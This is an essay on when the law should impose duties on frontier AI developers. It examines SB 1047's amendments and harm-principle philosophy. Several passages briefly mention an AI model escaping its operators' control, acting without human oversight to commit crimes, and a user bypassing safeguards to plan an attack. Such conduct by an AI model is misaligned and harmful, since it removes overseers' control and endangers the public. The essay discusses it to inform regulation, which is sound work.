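# Risky Conduct or Realised Harm: What Should Trigger Legal Obligations on Frontier AI Developers

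## What triggers a legal obligation on an AI developer

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Laws call these companies frontier developers and usually identify them by their computing power and revenue. In the 2020s legislators began to write rules for them because they were concerned that the models might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, or cause serious damage without anyone intending it. Much of the argument over AI legislation is about whether the law should apply as soon as a developer does something risky or only after someone has been hurt.

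A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, the developer's computers feed data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Anthropic (2024) told a committee of the California Assembly that a frontier training run may last several months. The resulting model is a set of files that the developer, or a thief, can copy. Deployment means making the model available for use. The company may make it available to its own staff or to customers over the internet. It may also publish the weights for anyone to download, which is very hard to undo.

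A legal duty can begin at any of these points:

- **Before training.** The developer must write a safety plan, say, or secure its computers before the run starts.
- **During training.** The developer must test the model at intervals, or stop the run if a test goes badly.
- **At internal use.** Staff may work with a model long before the public sees it, and a law can demand a risk assessment first.
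- **At release.** The developer must have safeguards in place before outsiders get access.
- **At an incident.** Someone steals the weights, or the model acts outside its operators' control. Nobody need have been hurt.
- **At harm.** People have died or lost property, and the developer must answer for it.

A duty has an act-centred trigger (economists say "act-based") if it begins when the developer does something, such as training a model, using it internally or releasing it, whether or not harm follows. The usual reason for such a duty is that the conduct may create an unjustified risk, meaning a chance of harm to others that the reasons for the conduct do not excuse. A duty that begins only when harm has occurred has an outcome-based trigger ("harm-based" in economics). A duty has an intermediate trigger if it begins with an incident such as a theft of model weights, which is more than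 risky conduct but less than a catastrophe.

### Duties and their enforcement

An obligation, or duty, is something the law requires a person or company to do or not do. A trigger is the event or condition that brings a duty, or its enforcement, into effect. A sanction is a burden, such as a fine, that the state imposes for breaking a duty. A remedy is what a court orders to prevent or correct a wrong. The two remedies that matter most here are damages, which compensate a victim for a loss, and the injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it and can be granted before any loss occurs.

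The definition of a trigger has two parts because the law must settle both what creates a duty and what allows a regulator, a prosecutor or a victim to act on a breach. Driving and animal-keeping provide an example of each combination.

| | A breach is enough for enforcement | Enforcement waits for harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Conduct switches on the duty** | Speed limits: police can fine a speeding driver on an empty road. | Careful driving: a driver owes other road users reasonable care on every trip, but a cyclist can sue only after an injury. |
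| **Harm switches on the duty** | Stopping after a crash: a driver who leaves the scene commits an offence even if leaving made nothing worse. | Keeping a tiger: the keeper owes compensation once the tiger mauls someone, and the victim's claim rests on the mauling. |

The same legal duty can be enforced in more than one way. In many jurisdictions, careless driving is both an offence and a ground for a lawsuit, so police can act against a careless driver before the driver has harmed anyone who could sue. The driver's duty is the same in both cases. People who argue about whether AI law should be "about conduct" or "about harm" are often thinking only about what the duty requires or only about when it can be enforced, so it helps to ask which they mean.

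### Timing, fault and forum

Lawyers commonly divide rules into those that operate before an event (*ex ante*) and those that operate after it (*ex post*). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for policymakers, classes licensing and pre-deployment testing as preventive measures and incident reporting as a responsive one. It finds elements of both in tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation. A judgment compensates the victim afterwards, and the threat of one makes companies more careful beforehand.

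Sorting rules by whether they apply before or after "the event" is useful, but it does not separate acts from outcomes, because the event can be either. A speeding fine comes after the driving but before any crash. If a state sues a developer in 2028 for skipping a required test in 2026, and nobody has been hurt, the lawsuit comes two years after the act, but the act is still what triggers it. Curl and Rozenshtein class incident reporting as responsive, yet a security breach that has injured no one can trigger it.

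Under negligence, a defendant is liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as blasting with explosives, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes however much care it took. The claimant must have been injured under either rule, but has to prove fault only under negligence. Moving AI developers from negligence to strict liability would therefore change who pays after a disaster, and perhaps how careful developers are, but enforcement would still begin only after the disaster.

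Negligence is hard to classify because the legal standard concerns conduct, but the right to sue depends on harm. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. If a driver reads messages for ten miles and hits nobody, the driving was careless, but no one can sue. If the driver hits a cyclist in the last mile, the cyclist can sue, and the court will spend most of its time on how far the driving fell short of what a reasonable person would have done. Legal theorists disagree about whether the driver who hits nobody has breached a duty or has merely been careless, but a negligence claim requires an injury on either view.

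The trigger for an obligation is also separate from the forum that enforces it. People tend to associate regulators with act-centred triggers, because inspectors can look for breaches before anything goes wrong, and courts with harm-based triggers, because private claimants sue after an injury. But a court can grant an injunction to stop a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and a legislature can set up an agency that can impose fines only after an accident.

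### SB 1047 and the August 2024 amendments

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, is a good example because the legislature changed its enforcement trigger partway through the legislative process but left most of its duties unchanged. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

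The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that further trained an existing covered model also counted as a developer if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

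Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol" setting out its safeguards, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. These duties therefore applied even if only the company's own staff used the model for ordinary work. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the use or release.

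The bill also had an intermediate trigger. A developer had 72 hours to tell the state Attorney General about any safety incident, such as a theft of weights or a critical failure of controls, that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. None of the bill's duties depended on harm having happened.

The August 2024 amendments to the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* reversed its conditions for enforcement. In the July version, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for any violation from January 2026 onwards. The penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations, or $10 million and then $30 million on a $100 million training run. But a court could grant an injunction only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk.

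| | July 2024 version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil penalty on a developer** | Any violation from 2026 | Only a violation that causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or that poses an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| **Injunction** | Only for a model that has caused such harm or poses an imminent risk | No harm condition in the bill |
| **Standard of safety** | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
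| **Specific tests** | Developer describes them before training | Developer records them before use or release |

The bill's duties still governed developers' conduct, but its financial penalty came to depend mostly on harm. That harm could be far smaller than a critical harm, since one injury or some property damage was enough if the violation caused it. An "imminent risk" could also justify a penalty, and the bill's list of definitions did not include "imminent". A court that interpreted the word broadly might have found such a risk in the release of a dangerous model without safeguards, which would have made the penalty depend much more on conduct. Penalties for auditors, for operators of large computing clusters and for retaliation against whistleblowers did not require any harm.

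Much of the pressure for the change came from Anthropic. In a letter of 23 July 2024, it offered to support the bill if the legislature replaced what it called "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Under its proposal, every developer of a model costing over $100 million would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not dictate the contents. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic justified liability for misuse by arguing that a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse, and so should have a duty to look into such uses and take reasonable measures against them.

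The company wanted the state to wait mainly because nobody yet knew what good practice was. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. A state agency with less experience might choose the wrong practices and then enforce them. The company also argued in its letter that deterrence should appeal to people who doubt catastrophic risk, because they could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in, at their own risk. But if a developer turns out to be wrong, the people its model harms also bear the consequences.

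The main argument also has a gap. Its objection to prescriptive rules concerns what a duty requires, and a legislature can meet that objection by making the duty flexible, as California did when it adopted "reasonable care". This leaves open whether the state may enforce a flexible duty before harm occurs. To oppose such enforcement, Anthropic would have to argue that officials could not reliably recognise a lack of reasonable care in advance, which is a stronger claim than that they should not write detailed rules.

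Anthropic wanted the state to keep the power to act before harm occurred against companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol, against false statements about one, and against imminent catastrophic risks. The legislature limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Under the final text, a developer that published no protocol would have faced no civil penalty unless harm or imminent risk resulted, and the Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an injunction. The legislature did not make some other changes Anthropic wanted. It kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had hoped to extend to 15 days, and the customer checks for operators of computing clusters.

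Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund on the sponsors' side, described the limit on penalties as a concession to stakeholders worried about "premature enforcement". Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* maintained that the narrower bill still protected the public. It also said the new injunction clause brought the bill closer to existing California law, which allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. On that account, the Attorney General would have had to show such a threat before stopping a release, but would not have had to wait for someone to be hurt. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, but called the injunction power "a vector for overreach".

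Critics thought the change undermined the bill's purpose. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary broadly friendly to the bill, concluded that the change "significantly decreases the protective power" of SB 1047. In ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and 'water down' California's AI regulation*, Bruna de Castro e Silva, a governance specialist at the AI firm Saidot, objected that a framework meant to make products safe before release now dealt with safety "only after damage has occurred".

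Both criticisms make the final text sound weaker than it was. Brookings thought the Attorney General could not sue until critical harm was imminent or had happened, but the penalty clause required much less harm than that and the injunction clause required none. De Castro e Silva noted that liability would also cover "imminent danger", which is hard to reconcile with a bill that acts only after damage, and her quoted remarks do not mention the injunction. Her objection does hold for the ordinary case, in which a developer skimps on testing and nothing visibly goes wrong. That developer would have broken the law but paid no penalty, and before an accident it could have faced at most a court order to comply.

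Brookings also pointed out that tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so SB 1047 mostly spelled out what such care involved. If that is right, the legislature brought the bill closer to California's existing negligence law by tying penalties more closely to harm. The bill's main additions would still have been published protocols, yearly audits, incident reports and a public official who could go to court before anyone was harmed.

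Some critics who had found the original bill too strict still opposed the amended version. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) quoted one of them, Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who called the changes "more about optics than substance" because they did little for universities and open-source developers. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mainly to its focus on the largest models. As a result, no court had to decide what would count as an imminent risk from an AI model. Later statutes use different triggers. New York's RAISE Act, for example, lets the state seek penalties for a missing report or a false statement, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026).

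## Whether the harm principle covers conduct that only creates risk

A state that fines a developer for a missing safety report restricts a company that may not have hurt anyone. Many liberals think the state needs a particular kind of reason to restrict anybody, and the reason they most often accept is harm to others. John Stuart Mill gave this idea its best-known form, now called the harm principle, in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that society may rightfully use power over competent adults against their will only "to prevent harm to others".

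As Mill understood it, the harm principle allows society to intervene before harm has happened. He thought a case left the province of liberty once there was "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to a person or to the public. In his last chapter he again wrote of "damage, or probability of damage", and warned that even this does not always justify restriction. For example, someone who wins a job causes the other candidates a real loss, but Mill thought society should leave such losses alone unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

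Mill's main example of prevention was the sale of poisons. He thought it undisputed that a government may take precautions against a crime before anyone commits it. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could ban its manufacture and sale. But people also need poison for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would affect them too. Mill also rejected requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, since this would make poison always expensive for legitimate users and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the product and quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness.

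These duties apply at the sale, whether or not a poisoning follows, so they have an act-centred trigger. Mill kept them light because he thought governments could abuse prevention more easily than punishment. Officials can fairly describe almost any lawful freedom as making some crime easier. They could say the same of much that a general-purpose AI model does, from explaining chemistry to writing code.

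Mill also thought that an earlier harm could justify special restrictions on the person who caused it. He thought the law should not interfere with ordinary drunkenness, but that someone convicted of violence while drunk could be penalised just for getting drunk again.

Mill's principle protects individuals, and he treated commerce differently. Trade is "a social act", he wrote, and society may in principle regulate it to prevent fraud or to protect workers in dangerous jobs. When a rule makes a product hard to obtain, the liberty at stake is the buyer's, not the seller's. On this account, a frontier developer would have a weak claim against regulation, and its customers would have a better one. Neither Mill nor the later philosophers who developed or attacked his principle were writing about AI, so every application to AI developers here is an inference from their principles.

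### Harmful conduct or harm prevention

Mill's sentence leaves open whose conduct the state may restrict. Under the harmful-conduct principle, the state may restrict only conduct that itself harms others or risks harming them. Under the harm-prevention principle, it may restrict any conduct if doing so prevents harm to others, even if something else would have caused the harm. D. G. Brown defended the first reading in 1972, and David Lyons replied with the second in 1979. David Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, also finds that the second fits Mill better. Piers Norris Turner addresses the separate question of what counts as harm. He defines harm broadly, without requiring that anyone's rights be violated, and a broader definition allows the state to restrict more under either reading.

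The harm-prevention and harmful-conduct principles differ most clearly over a duty to rescue. Suppose a bystander could pull a drowning child out of a pond at no risk but walks on. Mill thought society could compel easy rescues, as it could compel people to testify in court, because a person can cause evil by inaction. Brink doubts that failing to rescue causes harm. The child would have drowned if the bystander had never been there, so the bystander has not made the child worse off. The drowning still harms the child, and a law that compels rescue prevents it. The harm-prevention principle therefore permits the duty, while the harmful-conduct principle permits it only if failing to help counts as harming.

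A merchant might keep gunpowder in a cellar in town for forty years without an accident and so harm nobody. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, which argues against a recent revival of Brown's reading, grants that a sensible version of that reading must cover risk as well as actual harm. That version must also let the law prohibit a type of act that tends to cause harm, even if some acts of that type turn out harmless. With those refinements, both Brown's reading and the harm-prevention principle allow a ban on storing explosives in a town. Ordering the merchant's neighbour, who stores no explosives, to clear a firebreak across the garden might also prevent a great deal of harm. But the neighbour's garden endangers nobody, so only the harm-prevention principle allows that order.

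Suppose a developer carries out a very large training run and secures its computers properly. The model turns out to be harmless, and nobody outside the company ever uses it. May the state require the developer to report the run?

Someone who holds the harm-prevention principle can defend a duty to report the training of large models in the same way as a duty to testify in court. Most witnesses have harmed nobody, but courts need their evidence to stop people who do. Likewise, a regulator who knows which companies are training large models can better target its checks. This argument works only if the reports help prevent harm, so the principle does not support the duty if officials file the reports and never read them.

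The harmful-conduct principle supports the duty only if large training runs, as a type, tend to put people in danger. A lot therefore depends on how the legislature defines that type. If the type includes all computing, hardly any of the conduct it covers is dangerous. If it includes only runs that produce dangerous models, developers can't tell in advance whether the law applies. A threshold such as SB 1047's 10^26 operations is a compromise between these extremes. To rely on the harmful-conduct principle, a legislature would need evidence that models above its threshold are more dangerous than models below it. Under the harm-prevention principle, it would need evidence only that reports from developers above the threshold are useful.

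One drawback of the harm-prevention principle is that it lets the state burden people who endanger nobody, without limiting how heavy the burdens may be. Mill relied on a separate judgement about whether interference would do more good than harm. Brink suggests another limit, which is to read the principle as protecting only basic liberties, such as conscience, expression and association. On that reading, the state can tax people to fund roads and schools without showing that this prevents harm. A duty to report a commercial training run would probably also fall outside the principle's protection, and the state could justify it like any other modest regulation. A ban on publishing model weights might be different, because some people regard publication as a form of expression.

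### Whether imposing a risk already harms someone

Mill's wording covers risk, so a regulator who relies on Mill does not have to show that a risk is itself a kind of harm. A stricter principle would let the state restrict only conduct that has actually harmed someone. If a risk is a harm, even that principle would let the state act against a reckless release at once. Whether risk is a harm also matters in private lawsuits, because courts and scholars often state that tort law in general requires harm, as Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm*. People who had only been put in danger would have a better claim if the danger itself counted as harm.

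Philosophers use a case that Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, calls Roulette to test whether risk alone can harm someone. While Target is asleep, a housemate, Shooter, points a gun at Target and plays one round of Russian roulette. No bullet fires, and Shooter never plays again. Suppose Target never finds out, and so feels no fear or distress. Everyone should agree that what Shooter did matters morally. It is much less clear that Target is worse off, and on the usual account an event harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

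Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that a risk is a harm because most people would prefer that nobody gamble with their lives. If people's lives go worse when their preferences are unmet, then Shooter made Target's life worse while the round lasted, even though Target slept through it.

Critics object that this argument fails whether it relies on people's actual preferences or their fully informed ones. If actual preferences count, a risk harms only those who happen to mind it, and people often want things that are bad for them. If only fully informed preferences count, Target would know that the gun was not going to fire and would have nothing to object to. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer this objection, because a person can be well informed about the odds before the trigger moves without knowing the result, and will still object to the risk.

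Bowen raises a different objection, that the wish not to be at risk seems to be like a skier's wish for snow. A skier usually wants snow for the sake of the skiing, so if it falls and the skier never goes, the snow did the skier no good. Likewise, people want to be safe mainly so that nothing bad happens to them. If nothing bad happens, it is hard to see what Target has lost. Some people may want safety for its own sake, and a risk might harm them. But Shooter's act matters just as much if Target is not one of those people, so their preference cannot be the reason it matters.

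Bowen also objects that if risk is itself a harm, two people with identical injuries can suffer different amounts of harm. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and one victim has a 50 percent chance of receiving it while another has a 25 percent chance. If a risk does harm in proportion to its probability, the first victim suffers 50 units from the risk alone and the second suffers 25. If both then receive the shock, the first has suffered 150 units in total and the second 125.

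Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both victims end with 100 units of harm. But then the shock adds 50 units for the first victim and 75 for the second, so it does more harm to the person who was less likely to receive it. A defender could say that only the totals matter, but would still have to explain why the harm of a risk should disappear only if the injury occurs.

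The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, holds that a risk is not a harm. (He is not the Perry who co-wrote *Negligence Without Harm*.) He separates core interests, such as life, health and freedom of movement, from interests that derive from them. For example, Target's interest in not facing a gun derives from Target's interest in not getting shot. In his view, only damage to a core interest is harm, so Target, whose life and body are unchanged, has not been harmed.

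John Oberdiek agrees that a risk does no material harm but thinks it can damage a person's autonomy by taking away safe options. He compares it to a hidden trap, which removes the option of stepping safely on that piece of ground even if it never catches anyone. In another example, a bullet passes just beside the head of someone who never notices it. The person could have moved left a moment earlier, but doing so would have been fatal.

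Oberdiek's account works well for the explosives in the cellar, which make some streets less safe to use, but badly for Roulette. Target is asleep and not choosing between anything. Shooter could have ended all of Target's future choices, but Bowen points out that risking the loss of those choices is different from taking them away. It is also plainly wrong to shoot at babies and people in a coma, and the account has trouble explaining why, because they have little or no autonomy to lose. A catastrophic risk from AI would raise a similar difficulty. It might threaten people wherever they went and whatever they did, and if no option was safer than another, it would be hard to say which one the developer had removed.

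Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that putting someone at risk can harm them by damaging their dignity. Someone who shoots at a man in a coma treats him as a target and so denies his equal moral standing. On this view the man is harmed even if the bullet misses. Placani also replies to Stephen Perry, whose list of core interests includes dignity. Placani argues that if a risk can damage dignity, it can damage a core interest, and that Perry can deny this only by assuming that no core interest is involved.

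This is the best argument that Shooter harmed Target, but it may not cover Shooter's act. Placani limits the argument to people who create a risk because they want the harm to happen, and Shooter may have wanted only the thrill. An AI developer that releases a model too early does not normally want anyone to get hurt. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but leaves open which ones do. Bowen objects that Shooter's act is disrespectful because people have a duty not to endanger each other, so the disrespect cannot explain why the duty exists.

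Matthew Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, is sceptical about risk understood as the frequency of harm in a class of similar cases. He argues that creating such a risk should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if tort and criminal law require harm. Showing that an activity kills one person in a million does not show that it harms each of the million.

The better conclusion is that a risk can wrong someone without harming them. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe gives the case of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices the car. On several plausible accounts Beth wrongs Adam, and whether she also harms him is a further question. The police do not have to settle that question before they stop her. A principle that required them to would protect Beth while leaving pedestrians in danger, which is a good reason to prefer Mill's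 wording to the stricter version. Similarly, a legislature can justify a duty to test an AI model before release on the basis of the danger alone. Whether everyone exposed to the danger from an untested model could sue over it is a much harder question, and most of the arguments above count against allowing it.

### Large harms, small probabilities and other people's choices

If the principle covers risk, it needs some way to exclude trivial risks, since almost everything people do puts someone in a little danger. Mill did not say how likely a harm had to be. Joel Feinberg proposed in *Harm to Others* (1984) that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before the state may prohibit the conduct. The legislator then weighs the risk, which combines gravity and probability, against the value of the conduct to the person engaging in it and to everyone else. Brink suggests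 the same inverse relation to fill the gap in Mill's account.

A one in ten chance of killing one person and a one in ten thousand chance of killing a thousand people both come to 0.1 expected deaths. The example shows why a developer cannot defend a release simply by saying that disaster is unlikely, though Feinberg did not ask legislators to calculate so exactly. His rule also restrains regulators, who must count a model's usefulness in favour of release and cannot justify whatever restriction they like by imagining a large enough disaster. How to decide which risks the value of the conduct excuses is a separate question.

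Feinberg's weighing treats all routes to a harm alike. Andrew von Hirsch, a criminal-law theorist, argued in the 1990s that this is unfair when the harm results from someone else's choice. Peaceful begging might draw crowds that attract pickpockets, and a ban on begging might then reduce theft. But the pickpockets choose to steal, and a beggar who has nothing to do with them should not have to answer for it. Von Hirsch thought the state could fairly hold the first person responsible only if that person was somehow party to the later choice, for example by urging or helping to plan the crime.

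Suppose a stranger uses prompts to bypass a publicly available model's safeguards, then plans an attack with it. If the developer advertised the model to attackers or knowingly served this attacker, von Hirsch's condition is easily met. If the developer sold a general-purpose product to millions of people, it resembles the beggar more than the accomplice, and the condition would count heavily against making the release a crime just because a stranger might misuse the model.

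Anthropic argues for shared liability on the ground that a developer can train its model to refuse. This argument rests on control, not complicity. A developer may be able to prevent a crime without being complicit in it, just as Mill's chemist could prevent some murders by questioning buyers. Someone who accepts von Hirsch's limit can still support requiring the chemist to keep a register of buyers, because a chemist who fails to keep one is liable for that failure, not for the murder. The same is true of a developer's duty to test safeguards and secure the model's weights. The limit matters more for the penalty. If a developer that skipped a test would ordinarily pay a small fine but would face ruin if a terrorist happened to use the model, much of the penalty would depend on the terrorist's choice.

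Mill was willing to restrict people whose conduct leads to harm through others, and *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* gives several examples. He would have punished a policeman for being drunk on duty, even though it would be a burglar who took advantage and committed the burglary. He wanted stronger enforcement against people who receive stolen goods, because he thought nobody could steal for a living without them. He would also have allowed the state to punish someone who urged a killing, provided that an overt act followed and the state could show a probable connection between the two. This last rule is unusual in Mill because it allows punishment only after an outcome, and he applied it to speech, which he thought the law should leave as free as possible.

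Von Hirsch's limit does not obviously apply to a model that causes damage without anyone telling it to, because no stranger's free choice comes between the developer and the harm. His argument depends on the person who made the later choice taking the blame. Even if the model could be said to have made a choice, the harm is attributable to the company that trained or operated it unless people come to think that a model can take the blame in that way. A legislature that accepts von Hirsch's limit could therefore act earlier against loss of control than against misuse, even if it thought the two equally dangerous.

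### Independence instead of harm

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein argues that liberals should give up the harm principle because it fails to cover familiar wrongs that most of them would want to prohibit. His best-known example is a man who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets and leaves without a trace. The man has no right to be there, even though you lose nothing and never find out.

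Ripstein replaces the harm principle with what he calls the sovereignty principle. Each person should be free to decide what to do with their own body and property, subject only to everyone else's equal freedom to do the same, and the state may use force only to protect that independence. The napper violates the principle by using your house for his purposes, and someone who injures you violates it by damaging the body you need for yours. Ripstein regards this as a narrow basis for state power because it rules out restrictions that merely make people better off.

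The principle deals easily with Roulette. Shooter violates Target's independence by using Target in a game that Target never agreed to join, whether or not the gun fires. Ordinary risks are harder, because hardly anyone could act if every small risk violated someone's independence. David Sobel raises this objection in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* against libertarians who believe in very strong property rights, using the examples of mildly toxic pollution and planes that fly overhead. Ripstein's theory is not libertarian in that sense, but he also has to say which risks people must accept from each other.

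Ripstein does not solve the problem by making people liable for risk as such. Handfield and Pisciotta report in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* that he and Stephen Perry have both criticised closely related ideas as incompatible with central features of negligence law. Handfield and Pisciotta think those objections fail against the version they defend, on which people are liable for imposing risks of harm on others. If Ripstein is right, people whom a model merely endangers have no claim for damages against its developer. The state could still make safety rules, and could justify them by saying that people are not really independent of a company that is free to risk their lives as it likes.

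Defenders of the harm principle can reply that they also need some idea of sovereignty. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) notes that they often use one to decide how their principle applies, and that critics then ask what the idea of harm adds. In *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, Victor Tadros considers three requirements for criminalising conduct: that the conduct is harmful, that criminalising it prevents harm, and that it interferes with sovereignty. He concludes that each contains part of the truth but none is a valid limit on the criminal law by itself. That seems right for the cases here, because the napper does no harm and the bystander at the pond interferes with nobody, yet most people would allow the state to restrict both.

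### Training and deployment

The applications to AI developers in this table are again inferences.

| Principle | At training | At deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Only conduct that has already harmed someone** | No restriction on a run that has hurt nobody | Restrictions only after an injury, unless risk itself counts as harm |
| **Harmful-conduct principle** | Security and testing rules if large runs, as a type, endanger people | Limits on dangerous releases, and on releases open to misuse if indirect causes count |
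| **Harm-prevention principle** | Reports on harmless runs too, if the reports help to prevent harm | The same limits, plus duties on companies that endanger nobody themselves |
| **Feinberg's weighing** | Stronger duties as the possible harm grows, set against the value of the research | A ban only if the risk outweighs the model's usefulness |
| **Von Hirsch's limit** | Little obstacle to rules against accidents; a developer does not answer for a thief's later crimes merely because the thief took its model | Little blame for a stranger's misuse unless the developer was party to it |
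| **Ripstein's sovereignty principle** | Freedom to use one's own computers, subject to rules that protect others' independence | Limits on releases that leave people at the mercy of the developer's choices |

The principles differ more over training than over deployment. Even on a company's own computers, a model can do damage during training, for example by escaping its operators' control, and someone could steal it. If those dangers are real, every principle in the table except the first allows some duty to guard against them. If a particular run is safe, the case for restricting it depends on whether the restriction improves safety elsewhere. That kind of reason counts directly under the harm-prevention principle, but under the harmful-conduct principle it counts only if the run belongs to a dangerous type. Ripstein would need to show that the restriction protects people's independence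 and does not merely make them better off.

Mill's treatment of poisons suggests that a developer's duty at deployment may extend to warnings, records of who has access and perhaps questions about purpose. It counts against banning a model that people use mainly for innocent work. Two features of AI weaken the comparison. Mill's register worked by making it hard to commit a murder without detection, but detection is little help if the crime kills thousands or the criminal expects to die. The register also needed a seller who met the buyer. A developer that serves its model over the internet can keep such a register, but one that publishes the weights cannot, because anyone can copy them and pass them on. Mill would have allowed a complete ban on an article that had no use except murder. His remarks on poison give no clear answer for a model with many good uses and a small chance of enabling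 a massacre, and Feinberg's weighing is the better guide there.

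## When a risk is unjustified

Feinberg asked legislators to weigh a risk against the value of the conduct that creates it, but he gave them no rule for deciding when the risk is too great. An act-centred trigger needs such a rule, because a regulator who steps in before any harm occurs must be able to say what was wrong with the conduct. Judges have developed a test in negligence cases, moral philosophers have proposed a different one, and safety regulators often set a numerical limit on risk.

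A hypothetical case helps to compare them. A developer could take a precaution that costs $300 million before releasing a model. Skipping it would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. So in 999 cases out of 1,000, skipping the precaution would harm no one.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test in American negligence law comes from a shipping dispute. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted the mooring ropes. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether its owner had been careless to leave it unattended.

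Judge Learned Hand set out a test for when a risk is unjustified in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). He wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no figures on these factors. He noted that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, and he counted the attendant's freedom as part of the burden, since a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and left it to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

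In the invented case, the precaution costs $300 million (B). Skipping it adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a $1 trillion loss, so PL is $1 billion and the developer should take the precaution. If skipping it adds only 0.01 percentage points, PL is $100 million and the developer may skip it. B and PL are equal at 0.03 percentage points.

The formula depends on three premises. The first is that harms and burdens can be measured on a single scale, which in practice means putting a price on lives. The second is that a harm counts in proportion to its probability, so that a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion is as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. This premise is doubtful for catastrophes, because a large economy can absorb a loss of $1 billion, but a loss of $1 trillion might do further damage that no estimate of L includes. The third is that a loss to a stranger counts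 the same as an equal loss to the person who would pay for the precaution. That seems fair to the stranger, but it also means the formula gives the same result whether or not the people in danger share in the benefits.

The benefits lost by taking a precaution count toward B, the burden. Suppose the precaution also delays the release, and customers lose $900 million worth of use. That raises the burden to $1.2 billion, and the developer may skip the precaution even at 0.1 points. Developers therefore have good reason to describe their products as urgently needed, and a court applying the formula would have to check those claims as carefully as the estimates of danger.

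### Whether each person could reasonably object

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up harms across people, which Hand's formula depends on. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object only on their own behalf, so nobody can combine many small complaints into a large one. In one of Scanlon's examples, a worker in a television transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon holds that they should free him however many people are watching. Contractualists usually find the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

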